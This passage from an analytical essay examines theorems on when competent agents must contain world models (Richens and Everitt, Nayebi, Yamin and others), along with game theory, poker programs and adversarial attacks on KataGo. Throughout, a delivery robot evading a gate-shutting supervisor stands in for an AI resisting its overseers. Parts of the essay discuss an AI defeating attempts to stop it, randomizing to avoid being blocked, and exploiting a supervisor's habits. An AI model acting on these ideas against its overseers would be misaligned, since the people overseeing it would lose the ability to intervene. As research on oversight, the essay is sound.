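C is a constant. The limit halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ. The theorem assumes that both programs are deterministic and that nothing outside them interferes. It also assumes that, before anyone sees the record, each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. No procedure can compute K exactly, so a practical test would have to estimate it with something like a file compressor.

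Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large Δ very probably shares a lot of information with its world. The bolted-down machine shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose people push it left or right at random 1,000 times. Without the bolts, the record of its movements takes about 1,000 bits. With them it takes almost none, so Δ is about 1,000. Written as a program, the bolts are the single instruction "hold", which might take 20 bits, so they can share at most about 20 bits of information with their world. The theorem therefore gives the bolts, paired with any one sequence of pushes, a probability of at most about 2⁻⁹⁸⁰ (ignoring the constant). But the bolts hold against all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the total probability of these cases need not be small.

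Ruffini recognizes part of the problem. In one of his examples, the world multiplies its output by the regulator's, so a regulator that sends only zeros produces a very simple record while sharing almost no information with the world. He relies on the probability theorem to show that such cases are rare, but the theorem gives a bound for only one pair of world and regulator at a time.

The guard scores little better than the bolts on this measure, because "Go to the door where you see the intruder" is also a short program. If it takes 100 bits, the guard shares at most 100 bits with the world, even after blocking 1,000 attempts. What the guard sees later does not count, because M compares the two programs as they were at the start. A blindfolded guard with a copy of the intruder's list would share about 1,000 bits. Ruffini's measure can therefore detect a disturbance model that someone built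 in beforehand, but not what a regulator learns by watching.

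## Competence under many conditions: proofs that a model must be learned

The bolted-down machine counted as a good regulator because Virgo and colleagues required only that a system keep succeeding from at least one starting point. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems with a much stronger requirement, that an agent have low regret under many different conditions. Under both theorems, an observer who can find out what the agent would do in each condition can compute a model of its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt vary the environment and keep the goal fixed. Richens and colleagues later varied the goal within a fixed environment.

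Both theorems are about recoverable models, so neither shows that the agent stores a model or uses one to make predictions.

### Finding the point where the best route changes

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, for instance by fixing its value or swapping "yes" and "no", and leaves the other variables' tables unchanged. A *mixture* applies one intervention with probability q and another the rest of the time.

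Suppose the delivery robot has two routes, and the supervisor shuts exactly one of the two gates every morning. The choice depends partly on an alarm in the yard. When the alarm is on, the supervisor shuts the north gate with probability 0.8, and when it is off, with probability 0.1. The alarm is on 30% of the time. The robot can't see the alarm or the gates, but each morning it receives a true description of any intervention and then takes the route that is more likely to be open. An observer knows the list of variables and that the robot is trying to be on time, but not the three probabilities.

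The observer first forces the alarm on. The robot goes south, so the north gate must be the likelier one to be shut. To find out how much likelier, the observer uses a mixture. With probability q, the alarm is on and the supervisor chooses a gate as usual. Otherwise, the observer shuts the south gate and opens the north one. Let p be the probability that the supervisor shuts the north gate when the alarm is on. The robot's chances of being on time are then

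South: qp

North: q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp

South is better when q is 1, and north is better when q is 0. The routes are equally good when qp = ½, so p = 1/(2q). The observer varies q, finds that the robot switches routes at q = 0.625, and concludes that p = 0.8.

The observer then forces the alarm off, and the robot goes north. When these mornings are mixed with mornings when the observer shuts the north gate, the robot switches at q ≈ 0.556, so the supervisor shuts the north gate with probability 0.1 when the alarm is off. Since forcing the alarm on or off changes the gates, the alarm must be one of their causes. Finally, the observer leaves the alarm alone. The robot again goes north but switches at q ≈ 0.725, so the north gate is shut on 31% of ordinary mornings. If the alarm is on with probability a, then 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.31, so a = 0.3.

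The general proof works backward in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the agent's score to their causes, then to the causes of those causes. For an agent with no regret, it recovers every arrow and table upstream of the score.

The observer learns p less precisely from a robot with some regret. If the robot's chance of being on time may fall 0.05 short of the best, it can take either route whenever q is between about 0.594 and 0.656, and the observer can conclude only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. If the chance may fall 0.1 short, the range for p is 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that the observer may miss weak causal links. They also demonstrate the recovery in simulations of 1,000 random environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

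The theorem excludes agents with one action that is best whatever happens. The robot that always takes the tunnel is one, and we again learn nothing from its choices. The theorem would also exclude an AI that could use one standard precaution to defeat every attempt to stop it.

The theorem also has a few exceptions among finely balanced environments. For example, if the supervisor's mood made delays more erratic without changing their average length, and the robot's score depended only on the average, the mood would never change the best route. Such cases require an exact coincidence among the probabilities, so the theorem holds for "almost all" environments in the mathematical sense.

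### What the robot has to contain

Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model and present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for any goal defined on the same variables. Someone could therefore take the model recovered from a robot built for punctuality and use it to design a robot that gets stopped as often as possible.

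The punctual robot may not be able to do this itself. It might contain only rules such as "if the alarm is on with probability q and the south gate is shut otherwise, go south when q is above 0.625". The number 0.625 determines the supervisor's 0.8, but the robot never has to calculate 0.8 or treat it as a probability.

The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the term "world model" because the theorem, like Harwood's results, describes an agent's behavior, not its internal structure. The post compares the result to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which reconstructs a utility function from an agent's bets if the bets satisfy certain axioms. That theorem doesn't show that the agent stores the function and looks for its maximum. The comparison is apt, but the result is still useful in practice. An inspector could use a recovered model to find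 out what assumptions about its surroundings an AI's choices depend on, regardless of what the AI contains.

### A supervisor inside or outside the causal model

In the alarm example, the recovered model partly models the interferer, because it shows how the supervisor responds to the alarm. It includes this response because the supervisor's choice of gate affects the robot's punctuality, and because the robot has to do well when someone tampers with the alarm.

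A smaller network can describe the same depot using only the gates, with the supervisor appearing only as the source of interventions. On most mornings the supervisor does nothing, and the wind sometimes blows a gate shut. On others, the robot receives the message "the north gate has been shut" and goes south. The robot can have zero regret under every intervention on the gates. An observer could learn from the robot's choices how often the wind shuts each gate, but nothing about when or why the supervisor steps in, or whether a person is responsible.

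| Where the supervisor appears | A condition the robot must handle | What an observer can recover about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream of the robot's score | Someone forces the alarm on | How likely the supervisor is to shut each gate, with the alarm on or off |
| Only as the source of interventions | Someone shuts the north gate | Nothing |
| Only downstream of the robot's score | Someone removes the supervisor's logbook of late parcels | Nothing |

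The supervisor could behave the same way toward the gates in the top two rows, but the rows differ in what the robot has to cope with. The robot must respond correctly to the alarm's effect on the supervisor to handle a change in the alarm, but it needs only an effect model to handle a shut gate. So the claim that "an agent robust to interventions must model its environment" doesn't settle whether the agent must model the people who intervene. That depends on whether those people are part of the environment or the source of the interventions.

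Richens and Everitt point out that "upstream" variables include those that affect the score only through what the agent observes, as well as physical causes of delay. If the robot could see the supervisor's van and used it as a clue to the gates, the van would belong to the recovered model even though it never blocks a route.

The network could also include the supervisor's reasons. Suppose it had a variable for whether the supervisor was responding to a chemical spill or trying to stop the parcel from going out, and the supervisor tended to shut a different gate in each case. If a robot coped with interventions on that variable, an observer could work out from its choices how each reason affected the gates. But the observer has to supply the list of variables. The robot's choices show that one value of a hidden variable makes the north gate more likely to be shut, and the observer labels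 that value "spill". The robot could make the same choices if the variable were the setting of a two-setting timer rather than the supervisor's reason.

The network also limits how clever the supervisor can be, because it assumes that forcing the alarm on does not change how the supervisor responds to it. A real supervisor who learned of the tampering would probably stop trusting the alarm. One could add a variable for whether the supervisor knows about the tampering, but the robot would then have to do well under interventions on that variable too. Each addition to the supervisor's psychology in the recovered model requires the robot to succeed under a further set of conditions.

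Finally, the robot receives a description of each intervention, while real overseers seldom announce what they have done. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because an agent that copes without a description could also cope with one by ignoring it, so an uninformed agent must know everything an informed one must. This is correct, but it applies only if the uninformed agent keeps its regret low. No robot could do that if nothing it can see reveals that the supervisor has changed the gates, so the theorem would not apply. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes a related criticism, that the description reaches the agent through a sensor outside the modeled world, whereas a real agent has to notice changes with sensors that are part of that world.

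### A supervisor who reacts to the robot

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's action doesn't affect its score through the environment. The robot's choice of route meets this assumption if the supervisor shuts a gate before the robot leaves, but not if the supervisor watches which way the robot goes and shuts the gate ahead of it. The assumption therefore excludes most overseers, since they usually respond to what the agent does.

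Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this assumption. They use "mediation" for cases where an agent's action affects the score through the environment, as when an industrial robot moves objects it must later work on. They prove that adaptable agents must have learned a causal model in these cases too, and give an algorithm for extracting it.

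The version of the algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* requires the observer to know in advance which variables the agent's action directly affects, and with what probabilities. If the supervisor shuts a gate on seeing the robot set off, that reaction is a direct effect of the robot's action. The observer would therefore already have to know how the supervisor responds to the robot, which is what one would want the method to reveal.

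Slower reactions are easier to recover. In tasks with many steps, Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the agent's previous decision as an ordinary variable in the network. Suppose the supervisor shuts the north gate with probability 0.9 if the robot went north the day before, and with probability 0.2 if it went south. The observer can specify yesterday's route, mix that condition with one in which the south gate is shut instead, and find the value of q at which the robot switches. If yesterday's route was north, the robot switches at about 0.556, from which the observer can calculate the 0.9. The recovered probabilities describe how the supervisor responds to the robot, although a slow-drying floor could again produce the same numbers.

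Ceriscioli and Mohan similarly treat other agents as variables with fixed policies. In one of their examples, two agents share a goal, and an observer who can query only one of them recovers the causal structure and can then work out the best policy for the other. This scheme covers a supervisor with steady habits, but not one who keeps changing tactics to beat the robot, because that supervisor has no fixed policy to recover.

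The workshop version assumes that the agent is exactly optimal, and it needs many queries. The running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables already have more than a million joint settings. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) describes the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents as a topic for further work. One possible use is to find out which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, which could help limit power-seeking.

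### Changing the goal instead of the environment

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the clinic, then return to the depot", or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's actions can change the environment, so the recovered model can include a supervisor who reacts to the robot immediately.

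Their proof turns goals into bets. Suppose that whenever the robot enters the yard, the supervisor turns it back with probability P. An observer gives the robot a goal with two options:

- Sound the horn, then enter the yard 50 times and get turned back at most k times.
- Flash the lights, then enter the yard 50 times and get turned back more than k times.

The horn and the lights do nothing except commit the robot to an option. If P is 0.3, the robot should flash its lights when k is 14 or less and sound its horn when k is 15 or more. The observer sees where the robot switches and estimates P as 15/50, or 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment.

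For an agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper or the agent gets more reliable. For any failure rate δ below 1, the error goes to zero as the goal depth n grows, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can sometimes achieve deep enough goals.

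### Why a rare intervention need not be learned

The bound is much less informative about rare events. A goal of depth 101 is enough for the 50 entries to the yard, with one subgoal for the opening signal and two for each entry. If the robot's failure rate is at most 0.1, the bounds are:

| True probability of being turned back | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
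| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 471% |

When the supervisor turns the robot back once in every 100 entries, the guaranteed limit on the estimate's error is larger than the probability being estimated, so the estimate could be zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent may not have to learn some low-probability transitions.

A large upper bound doesn't prove that the agent can do without the information, but a direct calculation shows that it can in this case. With P = 0.01, the robot has a 60.5% chance of getting through all 50 entries without being turned back, so "at most k times" is the better bet for every k, including zero. A robot that treated the supervisor's intervention as impossible would place all of these bets correctly.

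The bound falls below P only when the depth exceeds about 220 if P is one in 100, or about 2,200 if P is one in 1,000. This makes sense because a small risk on each entry matters more to a robot that has to enter the yard hundreds of times without a mistake.

Strictly, the theorem assumes competence at every goal up to the given depth, including "keep entering the yard until the supervisor turns you back". A robot that treated being turned back as impossible might not know how to bring it about. But the proof uses only the bets, and few people would train a delivery robot to get itself stopped. An AI whose overseers rarely intervene could be very good at its ordinary tasks without containing even implicit information about how often they intervene.

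The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown. It requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a robot that the supervisor has switched off for good can't leave the off state. The bets depend on this requirement, since nobody can test a robot's expectations about 50 shutdowns if the first one is permanent.

The theorem also requires that the probabilities never change and that the agent sees the whole state. It would cover a supervisor who learned from experience only if everything the supervisor remembered were part of the state and visible to the robot. So the recovered model can contain a supervisor's immediate reactions, but the theorem doesn't cover a robot that has to guess what the supervisor knows.

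### Short-sighted agents

At depth 1, the bound gives the observer no information. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues considered *myopic* agents, which are optimal at goals that depend only on what happens immediately after their next action. They proved that no method can derive a useful bound on the environment's probabilities from such an agent's policy.

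A myopic robot would prefer the north gate to the south gate whether its chances of getting through were 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.02 and 0.01, so those probabilities can't be recovered from its choice. The either-or bets avoid this problem by making the robot bet on how often the same event will happen over repeated attempts, which takes more than one step.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* relates this to the problem with the good regulator theorem, that a trivial or constant policy can be enough for immediate control. The thermostat and the robot's simple motor controller are close to this case, because they respond to what is happening now or to a running total of past errors, and don't have to carry out a plan. An AI could likewise resist each interruption as it came, and the theorem would give no reason to expect it to have a model of the next one.

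### Tests on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For each agent, they found the greatest depth n at which its average failure rate was no more than 0.04. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the rate the theorem predicts for a fixed failure rate. The method also recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

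This is encouraging for extracting models from real agents, which will always fail badly at some goals. But the average error can be small even when the error on one transition is large. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If one estimate, such as the probability that a supervisor steps in, were completely wrong and the rest were perfect, the average error would be at most 0.0005.

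The same caution applies to a theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Its author, Aran Nayebi, assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average across the bets, and also allows agents that choose at random. The proof rests on a simple relation between regret and mistakes. Suppose one of two complementary bets wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability w, its failure rate relative to the best choice is

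δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

When the better bet wins 90% of the time, a failure rate of 0.1 allows the agent to choose the worse one 11% of the time. When the better bet wins only 55% of the time, the same failure rate allows the worse choice 55% of the time, so the agent's choice is almost no evidence of which bet is better. Low average regret therefore limits mistakes on bets with a clear favorite, and the observer can use the agent's choices on those bets to estimate the transition probabilities. Nayebi's guarantee is also an average, so if all 2,000 transitions count equally, an agent can fail every bet about one of them and add at most 0.0005 to its average regret.

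Cifuentes (2026), *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still requires the agent to do well on every goal in the test set, but also lets the agent choose randomly. The proof works only for failure rates below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between two complementary bets would win half the time, at least half as often as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing.

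The bound is looser for agents that use chance. With 50 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, their largest possible error is about 0.12 when P is 0.5 and 0.049 when P is 0.01, compared with 0.075 and 0.015 for agents that don't use chance. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough to recover a model. The number of goals of a given depth grows doubly exponentially with depth, so requiring competence at all of them is very demanding, and the smaller set makes the theorem easier to apply to real agents.

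### What the recovered probabilities leave out

Nayebi points out that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities may not reveal how events in the same step are related. If the alarm sounds and the supervisor appears in the same step, the recovered model gives the probability that both will happen after a given action, but it can't always show whether the alarm brought the supervisor or the supervisor set off the alarm.

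It also doesn't settle *counterfactuals*, which are questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Suppose one supervisor tosses a coin each morning and, if it lands heads, stops the robot whichever route it takes. Another supervisor tosses a coin to choose which route to block and leaves the other open. Each route fails half the time under either supervisor, so the robot's transition probabilities are the same.

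Suppose the supervisor has just stopped the robot on the south route. Going north would also have failed with the supervisor who stops it everywhere, but would have succeeded with the one who blocks a single route. Only the first is trying to keep the robot in the depot that morning, but a robot that makes one attempt each morning does equally well without distinguishing between them. If it could make a second attempt the same morning, the distinction would affect its chances, and a model of the longer task would have to include it.

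### When the robot doesn't know who is on duty

In the results so far, the agent either receives a description of its conditions or sees the whole state. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that get neither. A hidden condition stays fixed throughout each trial, and the agent must infer it from its observations. They ask what the agent must store in memory to do well under every condition.

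Suppose a strict supervisor is on duty on some days and a lenient one on others. Two steps into its trip, the robot reaches a fork that looks the same on both kinds of day. The strict supervisor stops anything that takes the shortcut, and the lenient one lets it through. These are the values of the two choices at the fork:

| Supervisor on duty | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0.6 |
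| Lenient | 1 | 0.6 |

The right choice beats the wrong one by at least 0.4. If each step of delay also multiplies the value of a result by 0.9, a result at the fork counts for 0.81 of what it would be worth at the start of the trip.

If the robot has no information about who is on duty, it must behave the same way on both kinds of day. It does best by taking the detour 60% of the time, which puts its score about 0.19 below the best possible under either supervisor. To do better under both, it must have received a clue, such as a name on the duty roster when it left the depot, and its memory must still retain some information from that clue at the fork.

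Yamin and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let ε be the most by which the agent falls short of the best score under either condition, let ρ be the least probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches the fork, let g be the gap in value between right and wrong choices, and let γ be the discount for each step. If the agent reaches the fork after t steps under both conditions, the distributions of its memory states there must differ by at least

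1 − 2ε / (ργᵗg)

The difference is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. With ρ = 1, γᵗ = 0.81 and g = 0.4, a robot that falls short by 0.05 must have memory distributions that differ by at least 0.69. If the supervisors are equally likely to be on duty, someone who could read the robot's memory at the fork could then guess which one it was with at least 84% accuracy. If the robot fell short by only 0.01, the difference must be at least 0.94. The bound reaches zero at a shortfall of 0.162.

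This claim covers the robot's internal state as well as its choices. Wentworth's theorem also required a memory to keep certain distinctions, but assumed exact optimality. Yamin and colleagues allow some regret and make no assumption about how the agent turns its history into a memory.

The memory must carry information about who is on duty, but that information can be very crude. After reading the roster, the robot could store the single instruction "detour" and discard the name. It would store the same instruction if it learned that a bridge on the shortcut had collapsed. An inspector who found this instruction could tell that the robot had prepared for an obstacle, but not whether the obstacle had anything to do with a person.

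The theorem does not require an agent's memory to distinguish two conditions when one action is good enough under both. If the detour were as quick as the shortcut, the robot could always take it and never remember who was on duty, as in the tunnel example. Similarly, a cautious AI that always acted as though somebody were about to step in might do almost as well as one that kept track of its overseers. If so, its memory would not have to distinguish the two cases.

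Nayebi and Cifuentes also have results for agents with incomplete information. Nayebi explains why the earlier proofs don't carry over directly. If the robot can't tell which supervisor is on duty, its chance of getting through is an average over both, and different combinations of supervisors can give the same average, so low regret doesn't identify the underlying probabilities. Nayebi instead proves that an agent with low average regret must keep histories apart in memory when they lead to clearly different predictions about the outcomes it has to bet on. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Cifuentes shows that a world model itself can also be recovered in partially observable environments.

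Yamin and colleagues add a condition under which an observer can recover more than a single distinction from an agent's memory. They introduce extra goals whose values depend only on what happens in the next step. If the agent's memory is good enough to estimate the values of all these goals for every action, an observer can decode an approximate model of the next step from it. At the fork, the observer could work out from such a memory how likely the robot is to be stopped on each path. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the values of the extra goals are predictions about the next step. But it shows what one would have to establish about a real agent before treating its memory as a model.

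They illustrate both theorems in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. Their baseline is a network with recurrent memory.

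## Countering an opponent with and without a model of that opponent

The strict and lenient supervisors at the fork each had fixed habits, so the robot only had to find out which one was on duty. If a supervisor watches the robot and changes tactics in response, what the robot has learned about the supervisor may stop being true once the robot acts on it.

### The cat and the mouse

Cybernetics grew partly out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. The device had to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow sorted goal-directed behavior by how it uses information about the goal. A snake's strike at a frog uses no feedback, because it is too fast for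 the snake to correct by sight. An amoeba uses feedback but no prediction, since it follows whatever it is responding to. A cat chasing a mouse uses both, and runs toward where the mouse will be.

Suppose a mouse runs along a wall at 3 meters per second. A cat that runs at 5 meters per second starts 4 meters from the wall, directly opposite the mouse. If the cat always heads straight for the mouse, it catches the mouse after 1.25 seconds. If it aims 3 meters ahead of the mouse, it needs only one second. But aiming ahead works only if the mouse keeps going. If the mouse doubles back when it sees the cat commit to that course, the cat ends up running the wrong way.

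Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished orders of prediction. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction, because it predicts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. These orders count moving objects, not layers of reasoning about what an opponent expects. An archer can hit a running deer without any idea of what the deer has noticed. In the terms used here, the cat has a disturbance model, which would work equally well for a toy mouse on a string. It would have an interferer model if it knew that the mouse it was chasing turns back when it sees a cat coming.

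### What the robot can guarantee

Suppose the supervisor blocks exactly one of the robot's two routes each day, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. If the robot always goes south, a supervisor who notices can stop it every day. Any other fixed schedule fails in the same way once the supervisor works it out.

A robot that tosses a fair coin gets through half the time against any supervisor. Let p be the probability that the robot goes north and q the probability that the supervisor blocks north. The robot's chance of getting through is

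p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

When p is ½, this chance equals ½ for every q. For any other p, the supervisor can block the route that the robot favors, which lowers the chance to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The robot therefore can't guarantee more than ½. The supervisor can also hold the robot to ½ by blocking a route at random.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two limits always meet like this in a game where two players with directly opposed interests each have a finite list of options and can randomize. This is the minimax theorem, and the number where the limits meet is the *value* of the game.

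Conant and Ashby's regulator faced fixed odds, so it didn't need to randomize. Against a supervisor who adapts, the robot's only protection is to choose its route by tossing a coin. This works even if the supervisor knows about the coin, as long as the supervisor can't see how it lands before choosing which route to block.

To find the right odds, the robot or its designer needs a model of the game, which is an effect model that covers everything the supervisor might do. Suppose a gap in the fence lets the robot get past a block on the south route half the time. A fair coin still guarantees only a ½ chance of getting through, but a coin weighted to send the robot north one day in three guarantees ⅔. If the supervisor blocks north, the robot gets through on the two-thirds of days when it goes south. If the supervisor blocks south, the robot gets through every time it goes north and half the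 times it goes south, for a total of ⅔. The best odds depend on the gap in the fence but not on the supervisor's habits or aims.

### Using the supervisor's habits

Now suppose there is no gap, and the robot has a record showing that this supervisor blocks north on 80% of days. By always going south, it can raise its success from 50% to 80%. But if the supervisor notices and starts blocking south, its success falls to zero. Going south only some of the time is a compromise:

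| How often the robot goes south | Success if the supervisor still blocks north on 80% of days | Success if the supervisor switches to blocking south |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 65% | 25% |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The robot can avoid most of this risk by continuing to learn. Each evening it knows which route the supervisor blocked. It can start with even odds, then raise the odds of going south by about 8% whenever the supervisor blocks north, and lower them by the same factor whenever the supervisor blocks south. A standard theorem about repeated games shows that over 1,000 days, this robot can expect at most about 19 fewer deliveries than it would have made on whichever single route was open more often. It can therefore expect at least 781 deliveries against the supervisor who blocks north on 80% of days, and at least 481 against any supervisor.

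This robot does better than the guarantee with only a running tally, which is a disturbance model. The tally works because the supervisor makes some choices more often than others, but it can miss a pattern in how the supervisor responds. For example, suppose the supervisor always blocks the route the robot used the day before. If the robot chooses at random, the supervisor blocks each route about equally often, so the tally doesn't help. But a robot that knows the rule can switch routes every day and always get through.

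The rule will stop working if the supervisor notices the switching, so the robot needs to know more about the supervisor to judge how long the rule will last. If the supervisor reads the delivery log only on Sundays, the robot can switch routes all week and go back to tossing a coin on Monday. The robot therefore needs only a model of the game to get the guarantee, and a disturbance model is enough to exploit a steady habit. It needs an interferer model to keep doing better than the guarantee against a supervisor who adapts.

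### Near-equilibrium play in poker

DeepStack (2017) and Libratus (2018), two programs that beat professionals at two-player poker, relied mainly on the minimax guarantee. They approximated a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game with opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy also achieves that guarantee, so a player who follows it and alternates seats can't lose on average. Pluribus (2019) used similar methods in six-player games, where the guarantee doesn't hold.

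Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, shows how such a strategy can include bluffing without a model of the opponent. Each player puts one chip in the pot, gets a jack, a queen or a king, and may bet one more chip. In equilibrium, the player who acts first bets with a jack, the worst card, a third as often as with a king. When an opponent with the queen faces a bet, there is a one in four chance that it comes from a jack. Calling therefore wins three chips a quarter of the time and loses one chip the rest of the time, which averages to zero, so the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. The right proportion of bluffs depends on the sizes of the pot and the bet, regardless of how timid or bold the opponent is.

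A player that is safe in this way wins less from weak opponents than it could. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, point out that near-equilibrium programs ignore what earlier hands revealed about the opponent. They built a program that reads the record of earlier hands, and trained it against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately weak players.

In Leduc hold 'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting, the program won 1.10 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand from the weak players it had trained against. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record from it, it won 0.54. Against weak players it had never played, it won 1.16 with the record and 0.52 without. A program trained without any record, and only against versions of itself, also won about 0.5, which suggests that the full program did not do badly without the record only because it had learned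 to depend on it. The full program still came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy.

About half of its winnings therefore came from information about the particular opponent. This fits the theorem of Yamin and colleagues that an agent must remember clues to conditions that call for different actions. But nearly all the weak players were fixed tables of probabilities. The "folder" in Kuhn poker, for example, never bets, whatever card it holds. One Kuhn player alternated between reckless and timid play every 50 hands, but on a schedule and not in response to its losses. The experiment shows the value of modeling an opponent's tendencies, but these opponents had no beliefs or aims to model, and none of them detected that the program was exploiting them.

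### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spots

In Go, both players see the whole board, so there is a best strategy that needs no randomness, but the game is far too large for anyone to calculate it. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves. When they search ahead, they use their own network to predict the opponent's replies, so they model the opponent as a copy of themselves.

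In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million. Yet human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

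The attacks differed in how accurate a model of KataGo they needed. An earlier attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, that attacker won 15% of games if it predicted replies from KataGo's network alone, and 88% if it simulated KataGo's entire search. For the ring attack, predicting replies from the network alone worked so well that simulating the entire search added nothing, at least when KataGo searched no more than 128 positions per move.

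The attacker did much worse against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, winning 6.1% and 3.5% of games. It was still predicting KataGo's moves, so its predictions were often wrong. But the attack didn't require a detailed model of the opponent, only the knowledge that such programs misjudge large rings of stones. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without using KataGo's network.

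KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defense and two others, and found that new attackers beat all three:

| Defense | Searched positions per move | Share of games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 512 | 81% |
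| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Against the second defense, the same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even when the defender searched 65,536.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. But the defenders learned to counter the particular attacks they had met, much as a motor controller with an oscillator cancels only pushes at that oscillator's frequency. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players easily learn to recognize. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a defender keep updating while an attacker is still learning, so that the defender is no longer a fixed target.

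Training against a varied population of opponents helps, but it hasn't produced a guarantee against exploitation either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in another two-player game, such training generally made players harder to exploit than a player trained alone. But an attacker trained against each of them still eventually won more than half of its games.

Go programs remain stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, he avoided fights and protected his early lead, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The next month, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by playing deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he also said he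 would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this when it defeated him in 2017. He can't test that claim, but the method he described resembles the attacks on KataGo.

### When worst-case play is not enough

No policy in that game can guarantee delivering more than half the parcels, and a robot that delivers only half isn't reliable. Its designers may be able to change the game. If the robot has ten routes and the supervisor can block only one, choosing at random succeeds 90% of the time. If it has two routes but makes five attempts a day, and the supervisor chooses afresh each time, it gets through at least once on 97% of days. Neither change requires information about the supervisor. If the designers can't add routes or attempts, the robot has to learn about the supervisor to do better.

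Hidden information can also make the guarantee too low. Suppose the supervisor blocks nothing, but each night a flood washes out one of the two routes at random. Only the supervisor knows which, and it puts a warning sign at one route. A robot that ignores the sign gets through half the time. If the sign is at the flooded route 90% of the time, a robot that trusts it gets through that often. If the supervisor always puts the sign at the open route, a trusting robot never arrives. To use the sign, the robot must know how its position depends on what the supervisor knows. Poker players also face hidden information, but because they know the deck, they can work out a safe strategy without knowing much about the opponent.

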